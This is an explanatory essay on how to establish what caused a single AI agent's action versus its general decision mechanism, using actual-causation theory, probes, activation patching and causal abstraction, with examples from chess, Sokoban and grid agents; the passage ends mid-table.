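# Explaining a Single Agent Decision: Actual Causes and General Mechanisms

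## Two questions about one decision

An explanation of an AI agent's action can answer either of two questions. The first is why the agent acted as it did on this occasion. The second is how the agent turns what it observes into what it does on every occasion. People often answer both with a single sentence. Suppose a robot turns right at a fork in a corridor, and an engineer reports that it did so because it predicted that the left corridor was blocked. The engineer may mean that the prediction caused this turn, but may also mean that the robot generally steers by its predictions and that this turn was one instance.

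The two claims need different evidence. Sending the robot to a thousand forks while varying its predictions will show how it usually decides. But someone investigating a collision wants to know what happened at one fork at one moment, and the thousand other forks provide only indirect evidence about that. Theories of actual causation provide criteria for judging claims about single episodes. The best known is by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The theory of causal abstraction provides criteria for judging general accounts of how a complicated system works. Both kinds of theory use the same kind of mathematical model, which makes the two questions easy to confuse.

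### Particular causes and general causes

The distinction is older than AI and appears in ordinary speech. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the particular claim that one man's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. The particular claim could be false even though the general one is true, because something else might have caused this man's tumour. Similarly, faulty brakes cause accidents in general, but investigators of one crash have to decide whether to attribute it to the brakes, the rain or the drunk driver.

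Philosophers distinguish type causation, which is general, from token causation, also called actual causation, which concerns particular cases. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. Type-level claims about an AI agent describe its general mechanism, meaning how it turns inputs into outputs across many occasions.

Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, lists some features of actual causation claims. They relate particular events, such as the throw of a stone and the breaking of a window. They also depend on what actually happened, so this stone caused the break even if somebody else might have broken the window. People usually make such claims after the fact and use them to assign blame and liability. An inquiry into a robot's collision has all these features.

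The difference in timing matters in practice. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) study a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles, and they want to explain individual crashes. They reject the type-level framework for this because it uses statistics over past experience to predict what will happen, whereas a crash that needs explaining has already happened and may be rare. A better-trained controller fails less often, and its usual behaviour reveals less about any one failure.

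A claim about what caused a particular event can be true when the corresponding general claim is false, and a general claim can be true when no particular case has occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives examples of both. A golfer hits a ball into a tree, and the ball rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one in general. The general claim that drinking a quart of plutonium causes death is true, although nobody has ever drunk one.

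Some philosophers hold that general causal claims merely generalise over particular ones, and others that particular causes are causes only because some general regularity covers them. Ellery Eells treated neither kind of claim as more fundamental and gave each its own analysis. A defender of the regularity view can reply to the golf ball example that hitting that tree, at that speed and angle, does reliably send a ball into the hole. That seems right, but the reply adds so many details of the episode to the general claim that the claim covers little else. "This agent acts on its predictions" is a much coarser claim, and it is useful because it leaves such details out.

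### Models, contexts and interventions

To reason about either question precisely, one needs a way to write down what depends on what. A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, fixing its value in terms of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
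- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program, so each equation works in only one direction. For example, turning down the flame changes how well done the meat is, but replacing the meat with a rarer piece doesn't affect the flame.

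The grill model takes four of its variables as given: whether the gas is connected, where the knob is set, whether someone presses the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. These variables are called exogenous, and those that the model explains are called endogenous. A context is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, and it determines what happens in one episode. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat. The model leaves out other conditions. For example, it has no variable for oxygen and assumes that there is enough of it.

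An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving the other equations alone. Suppose someone gets a low flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match. The model represents this by replacing the equation for Flame with Flame = 1. The meat then comes out rare, because its equation still holds. The gas level stays at 3, because an intervention changes only what lies downstream of it. This method assumes that one equation can be replaced without changing the others. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) therefore treat each equation as a distinct mechanism in the world.

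Most work on actual causes also requires that no variable affect itself through a loop, because without loops a context determines the value of every other variable. But robots act in loops, since a turn changes the camera image, which changes the next turn. Halpern and Pearl handle this by attaching times to events, so that the turn at one moment and the image a second later are separate variables.

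Researchers can carry out interventions on neural networks in practice. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a researcher can measure and overwrite any number inside a network, whereas nobody can reset one quantity exactly in an economy or the weather.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) uses "context-sensitive" to describe a method that takes account of which intermediate variables the analyst holds at their actual values. This differs from the sense of "context" in the grill example.

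### Why the equations do not settle what caused what

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) notes that structural equations now dominate the discussion of both type (general) and token (single-case) causation. In Halpern and Pearl's account, the equations represent general knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires. The analyst judges a single case by combining this knowledge with what happened on a particular day, for example to determine whether arson caused a particular fire.

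Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, note that a structural causal model does not by itself specify what counts as the cause of an event. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a window and breaks it, while Billy stands next to her holding a rock but does not throw it. A correct model makes the window depend on both children, since a throw by either would break it. Yet Billy's standing there with a rock did not cause the window to break. Identifying the causes also requires a rule that picks them out using the equations and the values the variables actually had. The model lacks this rule even though it is specific enough to describe one window on one afternoon.

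The obvious rule is the but-for test that courts use, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, with nothing else held fixed. The test gives the right answer for Suzy and Billy, but it fails in a case that Urbaniak and colleagues describe. A bank checks men's credit scores and rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies for a loan, and the bank refuses. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still refused. If her score had been better, the bank would have refused without looking at it. By the but-for test, then, neither her gender nor her credit caused the refusal, although the bank plainly rejected her for being a woman. SHAP, a popular method that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output, also fails here, because it tends to divide responsibility about equally between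 her gender and a credit score that nobody read. Neither method identifies which of the bank's two procedures applied to Alice.

The Halpern-Pearl definitions identify which events were actual causes of an outcome that occurred, given a model and a context. The test is whether the outcome depends on an event when the analyst holds suitable other variables fixed.

Causal abstraction helps answer the general question by testing whether a short causal model in human concepts (the high-level model) faithfully summarises a more detailed one (the low-level model). For an AI agent, the low-level model is usually its neural network. The summary is faithful if interventions on the high-level model have effects that match those of the corresponding interventions on the low-level model.

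The need for such a test also arises outside AI. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from human behaviour, which can be described in terms of firing neurons or beliefs and desires, and ask what it would take for the second description to be faithful to the first. For a neural network, the detailed description is already complete, including every weight. Geiger and colleagues observe that people still do not understand the principles behind the network's behaviour. A simpler account can provide that understanding, but they insist that it must not be a "just-so" story unconnected to what happens inside the network.

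### The fork agent

The robot at the fork can now become an exact example. Call it the fork agent. It has a world model, meaning a part that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to its own actions. It also has a habit, left over from training, of going right in scenes of a certain look, whatever the world model predicts. Three variables describe a decision:

- P = 1 when the world model predicts that the left corridor is blocked, and 0 otherwise.
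- H = 1 when the habit favours right in the scene, and 0 otherwise.
- A = 1 when the agent turns right, and 0 when it does not.

The scene in front of the robot is the context, and it determines P and H. P is 1 in half of all scenes, H is 1 in a tenth of them, and the two are independent, so both are 1 in 5 per cent of scenes. In the episode that needs explaining, the world model predicted a blocked left corridor, the habit favoured right, and the robot turned right, so all three variables are 1.

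What remains is the wiring between P, H and A, and here there are two possibilities.

In the parallel wiring, each route leads straight to the action:

- A = P or H

This has the form of Halpern and Pearl's forest fire, which breaks out if lightning strikes or if an arsonist lights a match.

In the priority wiring, the habit has to wait for the planner, the part of the agent that acts on the world model's predictions. Two more variables stand between the inputs and the turn. S is the planner's signal, and K is the signal that the habit sends on:

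- S = P
- K = H and not S
- A = S or K

The planner signals "right" whenever the world model predicts a blocked left corridor. The habit's signal gets through only when the planner sends no signal. These equations have the same structure as a standard example of a backup in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the metaphysics of causation, where one neuron makes a second fire and also inhibits a third that would otherwise have made the second fire. In the entry on counterfactual theories, the example is two assassins who aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger.

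The two designs differ inside, but their behaviour is identical. Putting the equations for S and K into the one for A turns the priority wiring into A = P or (H and not P). If P is 1, the agent turns right under either wiring. If P is 0, "not P" is true, and both wirings reduce to A = H. The full list of cases is short enough to print:

| P | H | Share of scenes | A in the parallel wiring | S | K | A in the priority wiring |
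|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Any statistic that involves only P, H and A is therefore the same for both wirings. The agent turns right in 55 per cent of scenes. It always turns right when the world model predicts a blocked left corridor, and one time in ten when it doesn't. The prediction is present in ten of every eleven right turns. Given these figures, most people would say that the fork agent turns right because of what it predicts, which is fair as a rough generalisation for either wiring.

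Experiments on P and H do not distinguish the wirings either, because forcing P to 0 or H to 1 only moves the agent from one row of the table to another, and the two columns for A agree in every row. To find a difference, an engineer has to look at what happens between the inputs and the turn. Geiger and colleagues want explanations of networks to describe this intermediate level, rather than only the relation between input and output.

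The but-for test doesn't identify a cause in the episode itself, which is the last row of the table. Without the prediction, the agent still turns right. In the parallel wiring, the habit is already driving a right turn, and in the priority wiring, S drops to 0, which lets the habit through, so K becomes 1. Without the habit, the prediction is enough to produce the turn under either wiring. By this test, neither the prediction nor the habit caused the turn, which can hardly be right, since the agent had no other route to a right turn.

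The two wirings still produced the turn differently. In the parallel wiring, the prediction and the habit both contributed to it. In the priority wiring, K was 0, so the habit contributed nothing, although it was available as a backup. You could not tell which of these happened from a log of everything the robot saw and did. Did the robot turn right because it predicted that the left corridor was blocked? Is the answer the same for both wirings?

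## Did the agent make a prediction when it decided?

In the fork agent, P was 1 by stipulation. With a real robot, someone first has to establish that the robot made the prediction, because a prediction it never made cannot have caused the turn. Halpern and Pearl's definitions also require an actual cause to be something that happened in the episode.

How hard it is to find out whether an agent made a prediction depends on its design. Some agents simulate possible futures each time they choose, and engineers can save the simulations. Others simulate futures only while they are learning. Still others have no separate world model, so engineers have to look for any prediction in their activations, the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output.

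### Predictions that leave a record

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, makes predictions when it chooses an action. It uses a learned model of its environment to search through a tree of possible future actions, then chooses the action with the best long-run prospects. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses MuZero as an example of planning at decision time, which it distinguishes from using a model during training. Sampling planners, which are common in robotics, use a simpler method. They draw many candidate sequences of actions, and for each one the world model predicts the future states step by step, producing a rollout. They score the rollouts, carry out the first action of the best one, and start again.

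If the fork agent worked this way, an engineer could save the rollouts and check whether any of them entered the left corridor and met an obstruction. A search with a limited budget might never have tried going left. In that case the agent made no prediction about the left corridor, even though its world model could have produced one.

The contents of the rollouts also matter. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that MuZero's model predicts only quantities relevant to planning. Such a model need not represent corridors or obstructions. Its rollouts for the left branch might show only a low expected score, which could reflect an obstruction, a long detour or a bad estimate. The log would then support the claim that the agent predicted a bad outcome from going left, but not the claim that it predicted the left corridor was blocked.

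An agent can also have a world model available and not use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models a simulator as an optional tool. At each step the agent could act or first try an action in the simulator. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

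| Model | Tasks with at least one simulation | Success without the simulator | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
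| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

GPT-5 ran no simulation in about four fifths of its tasks, so the simulator's predictions can't explain its actions in those tasks. Simulation was even rarer on questions about pictures, where the simulator was a video generator. Five of the nine models used it on fewer than 1 per cent of those questions, and GPT-5 never used it.

Accurate predictions did not help much either. Six of the nine models did worse on the agent tasks with the simulator available, and performance fell further when agents had to simulate before acting. Qian and colleagues report that agents often repeated simulations without making progress, or discounted the results and grew more confident in a mistaken first belief. A simulation in the log therefore shows that the agent had a prediction, but not that the prediction affected what it did. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier,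 so the rates may not hold for current agents. The rates matter less for explaining a single episode, because an investigator can check whether the agent called the simulator before that action.

### Predictions made only in training

Dreamer agents use their world model differently. A Dreamer agent keeps a latent state, a compact summary of what it has observed so far. During training, the world model generates imagined futures, called rollouts, from such states, and a separate part called the policy learns to choose actions that do well in them. When the trained agent acts, it updates its latent state with the latest observation, and the policy turns that state directly into an action without running any rollouts.

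Suppose the robot at the fork were an agent of this kind. In training, many imagined trips down obstructed corridors ended badly, and the policy came to favour turning right in scenes like those. At the fork, the policy received a latent state and produced a right turn. "It turned right because it predicted that the left corridor was blocked" would then be a fair account of how the robot came to have this policy, but false of this decision. In terms of the fork agent's variables, the turn would count as habit, because earlier predictions shaped H but the robot did not compute P at the fork.

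Training shapes the latent state to support predictions, so the state may carry information about what lies ahead even when the agent runs no rollout. But the policy may not use this information. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes a state that is sufficient for prediction from one that is sufficient for control. The first can omit distinctions that matter for reward, and the second can omit most of what the camera will show next. To find out whether a Dreamer-style robot's latent state contained a prediction about the corridor, and whether the policy responded to it, an engineer has to look inside the network, just as with an agent that has no world model.

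### Why decoding a prediction is not enough

The usual tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recover some quantity from a network's activations. For the robot, an engineer would record the activations at many forks just before the turn, label each record by whether the left corridor turned out to be blocked, fit the probe to some of the records, and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. If the probe does well on new forks, the activations contain enough information for a simple rule to predict whether the corridor is blocked.

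This doesn't yet show that the robot predicted anything. Suppose warning signs usually stand at the entrances to blocked corridors. The probe would then score well even if the network registered only the sign. It would have found a representation of the present scene, even though the engineer labelled the data with facts about the future.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies a real case of this problem in language models that complete rhyming couplets. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write a second line that ends in "night". In the largest models of three families, a probe on the activations at the line break could often predict the rhyme word before the model had written any of the second line. This doesn't establish that the model had planned the word, because "fright" is already in the text, and activations that only carried information about "fright"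 would also help a probe guess "night".

To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a run on a line with a different rhyme. This technique, activation patching, is a form of interchange intervention, which means running a network on one input while giving some internal part the value it takes on another. In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement switched the couplet to the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, but patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so those two models relied on the word already in the text. The Gemma result shows only that information about the rhyme passes through the line break, because the test measured the rhyme sound and not whether the model had chosen a particular word.

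Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases where the present scene is a poor guide to the future. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed language-model agents that moved around a five-by-five grid with obstacles. A simple rule that ignores obstacles and picks the move that brings the agent closer to the goal works in many positions, but it fails when a detour is necessary. The probe still ranked the moves correctly in positions that required a detour. An engineer could create similar cases at the fork by putting signs in front of some clear corridors and leaving some obstructions unmarked.

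Even if the network contains the prediction, the agent may not act on it. In the grid, Luo and colleagues found that the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of positions, depending on the model. The agent chose the best move and the probe missed it in less than 2 per cent. In a simulated web shop, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of cases. Some of this gap may come from the probe, because the researchers trained it on the correct values and it may combine information that the network never combines. Still, the gap is a clear reason not to infer that the agent acted on a prediction just because a probe could read it. Kim lists treating probes as evidence of planning among the field's evaluation mistakes.

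The remedy is to change the representation and watch the behaviour. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), the standard for such work is that the policy must change as it would if the state of the world had changed. Just any change in behaviour is not enough, because damaging a network almost anywhere can change what it does. If an engineer edits the robot's activations so that they represent a clear left corridor, the robot should become more willing to go left, and it should otherwise drive normally.

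A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Luo and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction, the effects on the agents' choices were limited and inconsistent. They had more success with a direction learned from how activations naturally differ when the values of actions differ. The best direction for reading a quantity out of a network may not be the one the network uses, so a probe-based edit that does nothing doesn't show whether the prediction mattered.

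### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers began applying this kind of test to game-playing networks before most of the language-model work. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. They removed the search and kept the policy network, which chooses a move from the current board in a single pass. This network had learned from the results of searches by an earlier model, so predictions had shaped its policy. They tested whether it also looked ahead on its own.

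One of their puzzles shows the method. White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the rook's move is the third. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations on h4 might affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each board slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, hoping to target whatever Leela computes beyond simple patterns. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, replacing the third move's target square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on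 average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's target, the most influential of the remaining 61 squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

A further experiment makes it less likely that h4 matters only because of the present board, for example as a weak point in Black's position. The network's attention heads pass information between squares, and some of them follow the legal moves of a particular piece. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would arrive there. In the example, this would keep the network from computing what a rook on h4 would attack, although no rook is there yet. Blocking these heads reduced the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had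 little effect.

The team also trained a probe that identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. These results come from a narrow set of positions, about 22,500 puzzles selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version did not. The researchers don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and other processing can override a network's look-ahead. Anyone using look-ahead to explain an ordinary Leela move would need evidence about that position.

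*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer sequences. Leela also contained information about the fifth and seventh moves, though it was much weaker for the seventh. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two lines of play. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, which suggests that the network compares alternatives by their later consequences.

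Cruz concedes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. This may matter less than it seems for explaining a decision, which requires only a state that represents the future event and influences the choice. A network could predict without searching if it learned to recognise, from the pattern of pieces, that a rook will be able to mate on h4. Knowing whether search or recognition produced the prediction would still help to tell where such predictions are likely to fail.

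### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues asked whether an agent without a built-in world model can learn to plan. Their agent plays Sokoban, in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a network that carries its activations forward from one step to the next. Each of its three layers holds 32 activations for every square of the grid, and the network runs three rounds of computation before each move. DRC agents outperform MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more levels when experimenters make them stand still for a few steps before moving. Planning could explain this behaviour, but so might a large set of rules of thumb. Bush and colleagues therefore count the agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,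 and is influenced by them when it acts.

They probed for two concepts, each of which applies to a single square:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never".
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

The correct answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode had ended. Agent Approach Direction describes the agent's own future movements, while Box Push Direction also describes how the environment will change. At the fork, Agent Approach Direction would correspond to a plan to go right. A claim that the robot predicted an obstruction is about the environment and needs separate evidence.

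The main probes used only the agent's 32 activations at each square. Bush and colleagues also trained identical probes on the raw board. They scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, because accuracy would be misleading when the right answer for most squares is "never". In the second layer, the activation probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions, while the raw-board probes scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the other. When both kinds of probe could use a three-by-three patch of squares, the raw-board probes' scores rose to about 0.4 and the activation probes' scores rose only slightly.

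These baselines show that the probes weren't computing the answers from the nearby contents of the board. They don't fully rule out that the agent was representing the current board rather than a prediction, since its activations at one square can draw on the whole board, while a raw-board probe uses only a small patch. The agent might, for example, have marked squares that lie between a box and a target. To find out what the representations did, the researchers had to intervene on them.

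They built levels with a short solution, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path. In Box-Shortcut levels, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. A probe has a list of weights for each answer, and the researchers added these weights to the agent's activations:

- new activations = old activations + the probe's weights for the chosen answer

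On the short route, they added the weights for "never" at every step. On the first square of the long route, they added the weights for the relevant direction until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. They repeated the experiment with five trained probes and five random ones.

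| Levels | Weights added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-Shortcut | Random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-Shortcut | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-Shortcut | Random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better on average, but the random ones did surprisingly well. The random probes' results in Agent-Shortcut levels varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. In the third layer they averaged 27.8 per cent, so with that much variation, at least one of the five must have succeeded in well over half the levels. An arbitrary disturbance can evidently send the agent the long way round. The Box-Shortcut result in the third layer is more persuasive, because random weights almost never worked there.

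The follow-up experiments add some support. Interventions that were too weak or too strong succeeded less often, as one would expect if strong ones push the network into states it never normally enters. Leaving out the "never" part reduced success much more in Agent-Shortcut levels than in Box-Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares, and plans box routes differently. When they decoded the agent's plan after some of the interventions, it now followed the long route.

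All the interventions so far made the agent choose a worse route, but damaging its network can do that too. The researchers therefore built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor the agent will need later. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but most of them when it had extra time. Adding the missing part of the plan to its activations let it solve levels without the extra time. The effect varied by layer, and in the second layer one version of the intervention did no better than random weights. Still, damage alone seems unlikely to make an agent solve a puzzle it otherwise fails.

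### From many scenes to one episode

The corridor levels also show why the timing of a prediction matters. In a related set, the agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors, but three extra steps for the longest. When the researchers decoded its plans, they saw a route grow backwards from the far end of the corridor. Once the route reached the entrance, the agent dropped the bad push. If it had to move before then, it made the push. An agent can therefore be able to predict a consequence reliably, given time, without having predicted it when it acted. An investigator has to decode the activations from before the action, since a prediction that appears one step later cannot have caused the action.

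The probability that a probe's reading is correct in a particular scene also depends on how common the prediction is, not just on the probe's score over many scenes. Suppose a probe for the fork agent detects the prediction in 90 per cent of the scenes where it is present and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others. P is 1 in half of all scenes, so a positive reading is right nine times out of ten. But if the robot made the prediction in only one scene in a hundred, the same probe would give a correct positive reading in 0.9 per cent of scenes and a false alarm in 9.9 per cent, so a positive reading would be right only about one time in twelve. Rare predictions are often the ones that matter after an accident, so the investigator needs to know how common the prediction is in scenes like the one being investigated.

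Another difficulty is that Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did, so if the probe detects a plan that the agent formed and then abandoned, the detection counts as an error. The abandoned plan may be the important one to someone investigating a collision, for instance if the robot slowed down for an obstruction that it briefly predicted. A probe's accuracy on final outcomes doesn't directly measure how well it detects such plans. To measure that, the investigator would need test cases in which the robot changes its plan, like the Sokoban levels where Bush and colleagues added or removed a wall partway through and watched the decoded route change.

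## Testing a general account of how the agent decides

Suppose an engineer has found the activations that carry the robot's prediction, and editing them changes how it turns. The engineer may now want to claim that, in every scene, the robot follows its predictions and falls back on habit only when the planner produces no output. Causal abstraction is a way to test this broader claim about how the parts of the decision fit together.

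### Two routes to the same state

The test has four ingredients:

- The low-level model is the robot's network. Its variables are the activations, and the weights supply an equation for each one.
- The high-level model is the engineer's account, in this case the priority wiring: S = P, K = H and not S, A = S or K.
- The state map, written τ (tau), translates the activations into values of the high-level variables. For example, K might be 1 when the average of a certain twenty neurons is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The map can ignore neurons that have no place in the account.
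- The intervention map, written ω (omega), pairs interventions on the network with interventions on the account. Setting all twenty neurons to zero corresponds to setting K = 0. Setting just one of them to zero corresponds to nothing, because K could still take either value.

The account is an abstraction of the network if two routes lead to the same state. On one route, the engineer intervenes on the network, lets it run, and summarises the resulting activations with τ. On the other, the engineer makes the matching intervention on the high-level model and solves its equations. Geiger and colleagues express the requirement as one equation, which in simplified notation is:

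- τ(network after intervention i) = high-level model after intervention ω(i)

The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers, and on all the high-level variables, not only the action.

In an example from Beckers and Halpern, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each voter, one for each advertisement and one for the total vote. The high-level model replaces the individual voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33, one of which might be older, wealthy voters, and replaces the overall total with who won. Members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. To check that the models match, one can run an advertisement in the low-level model and add up the votes by group, then run it in the high-level model and read off the group totals.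 Each result should have the same probability in both models.

In this example, ω can't map every low-level intervention to a high-level one. Fixing the votes of all 33 members corresponds to setting the group's total to a particular value, but making only voter 3 vote yes doesn't, because the total could still be anywhere from 1 to 33.

### Closing the loopholes

The matching requirement is easier to satisfy than it looks. Beckers and Halpern start from exact transformation, a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017, and tighten it in steps. An exact transformation relates models that assign a probability to each context, and the two routes must give the same probabilities for every intervention on an allowed list. The modeller chooses the context probabilities, the list, τ and ω, and these choices leave loopholes in the definition.

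One loophole in the definition of an exact transformation is the choice of probabilities. Suppose a model of an election and a model of a thermostat are each certain to be in one particular context, and no interventions are allowed. A map that sends every state of the election to the thermostat's one actual state satisfies the definition, and so does a similar map in the other direction. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although the two are unrelated. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, which must work for every assignment of probabilities to the low-level contexts.

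A free choice of ω is also a problem because it can match models with different causal relationships. Suppose that X₁ fixes the value of X₂ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. The allowed interventions set X₁ alone in the first model, and set both variables to the same value in the second. If ω pairs "set X₁ to 1" with "set both to 1", the models match even though X₁ affects X₂ in only one of them. Letting τ determine ω prevents this. A low-level intervention then corresponds to a high-level one only if τ maps the states possible under the first to exactly the states possible under the second. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every high-level state. Otherwise the high-level model could include an extra variable with no low-level counterpart, and the model's equations could be arbitrary whenever that variable took an unused value. A relation that meets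 both conditions is a τ-abstraction.

A τ-abstraction still has to match only for interventions on the allowed list, which could be very short. Strong abstraction instead requires a match for every intervention that τ can translate, and the translations must cover every possible intervention on the high-level model. This requirement can be too strict. For example, an object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, so under the definition it counts as doing nothing to the energies, even though it changes them. The energy model is therefore not a strong abstraction, but it is still a useful summary for someone who never changes the mass alone.

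The strictest relation, constructive abstraction, is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. It covers the common practice of combining many small variables into a large one, as with the groups of voters, and Beckers and Halpern expect it to be the most useful in practice. They suspected, but did not prove, that nearly every strong abstraction is constructive. For the robot, a constructive abstraction would identify which neurons carry the habit's signal and which carry the planner's.

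### Swapping activations between two scenes

Nobody can check every intervention on a network. Activations can take endless combinations of values, and most never occur in operation, so it is unclear what they would mean in the high-level model. Interchange interventions avoid this by using only values that the network produces on some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) accordingly treats the relation they test as constructive abstraction restricted to such values. The procedure has five steps:

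1. Choose a base scene, a source scene and a high-level variable.
2. In the high-level model, find the variable's value in the source scene. Set the variable to that value in the base scene and solve for the action.
3. Run the network on the source scene and record the activations aligned with the variable.
4. Run the network on the base scene, overwrite those activations with the recorded ones, and let everything downstream of them recompute.
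5. Compare the two actions.

Suppose the engineer has aligned K with some neurons on the habit route and believes that the fork agent has the priority wiring. The base is a scene with P = 0 and H = 1, and the source is a scene like the episode, with P = 1 and H = 1. The robot turns right in both. In the source, S = 1, so K = 0. In the base, S = 0, so setting K to 0 gives A = 0. If the engineer is right, copying those neurons' activations from the source into the base should stop the robot from turning right.

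In a robot with the priority wiring, the account passes the test. The planner silences the habit neurons in the source scene, and the swap carries that silence into a scene where only the habit was producing the turn, so the robot no longer turns right. In a robot with the parallel wiring, nothing silences those neurons. They carry H, which is 1 in both scenes, so the robot still turns right and the account fails. A single swap can therefore distinguish two designs that behave identically in every scene.

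Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the high-level model and the network give the same output. It compares only outputs, so it demands less than the full matching requirement. If the base and source are always the same scene, it reduces to ordinary accuracy at reproducing the agent's behaviour. Geiger and colleagues define it relative to a probability distribution over interventions, and the choice of distribution can matter enormously. Suppose the robot really has the parallel wiring, and the engineer tests the mistaken priority account by swapping K. The account fails only when P = 0 in the base and both P and H are 1 in the source. Its accuracy then depends on how the engineer picks the scenes:

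| Choice of scenes | Accuracy of the mistaken account |
|---|---|
| Base and source drawn as scenes naturally occur | 97.5% |
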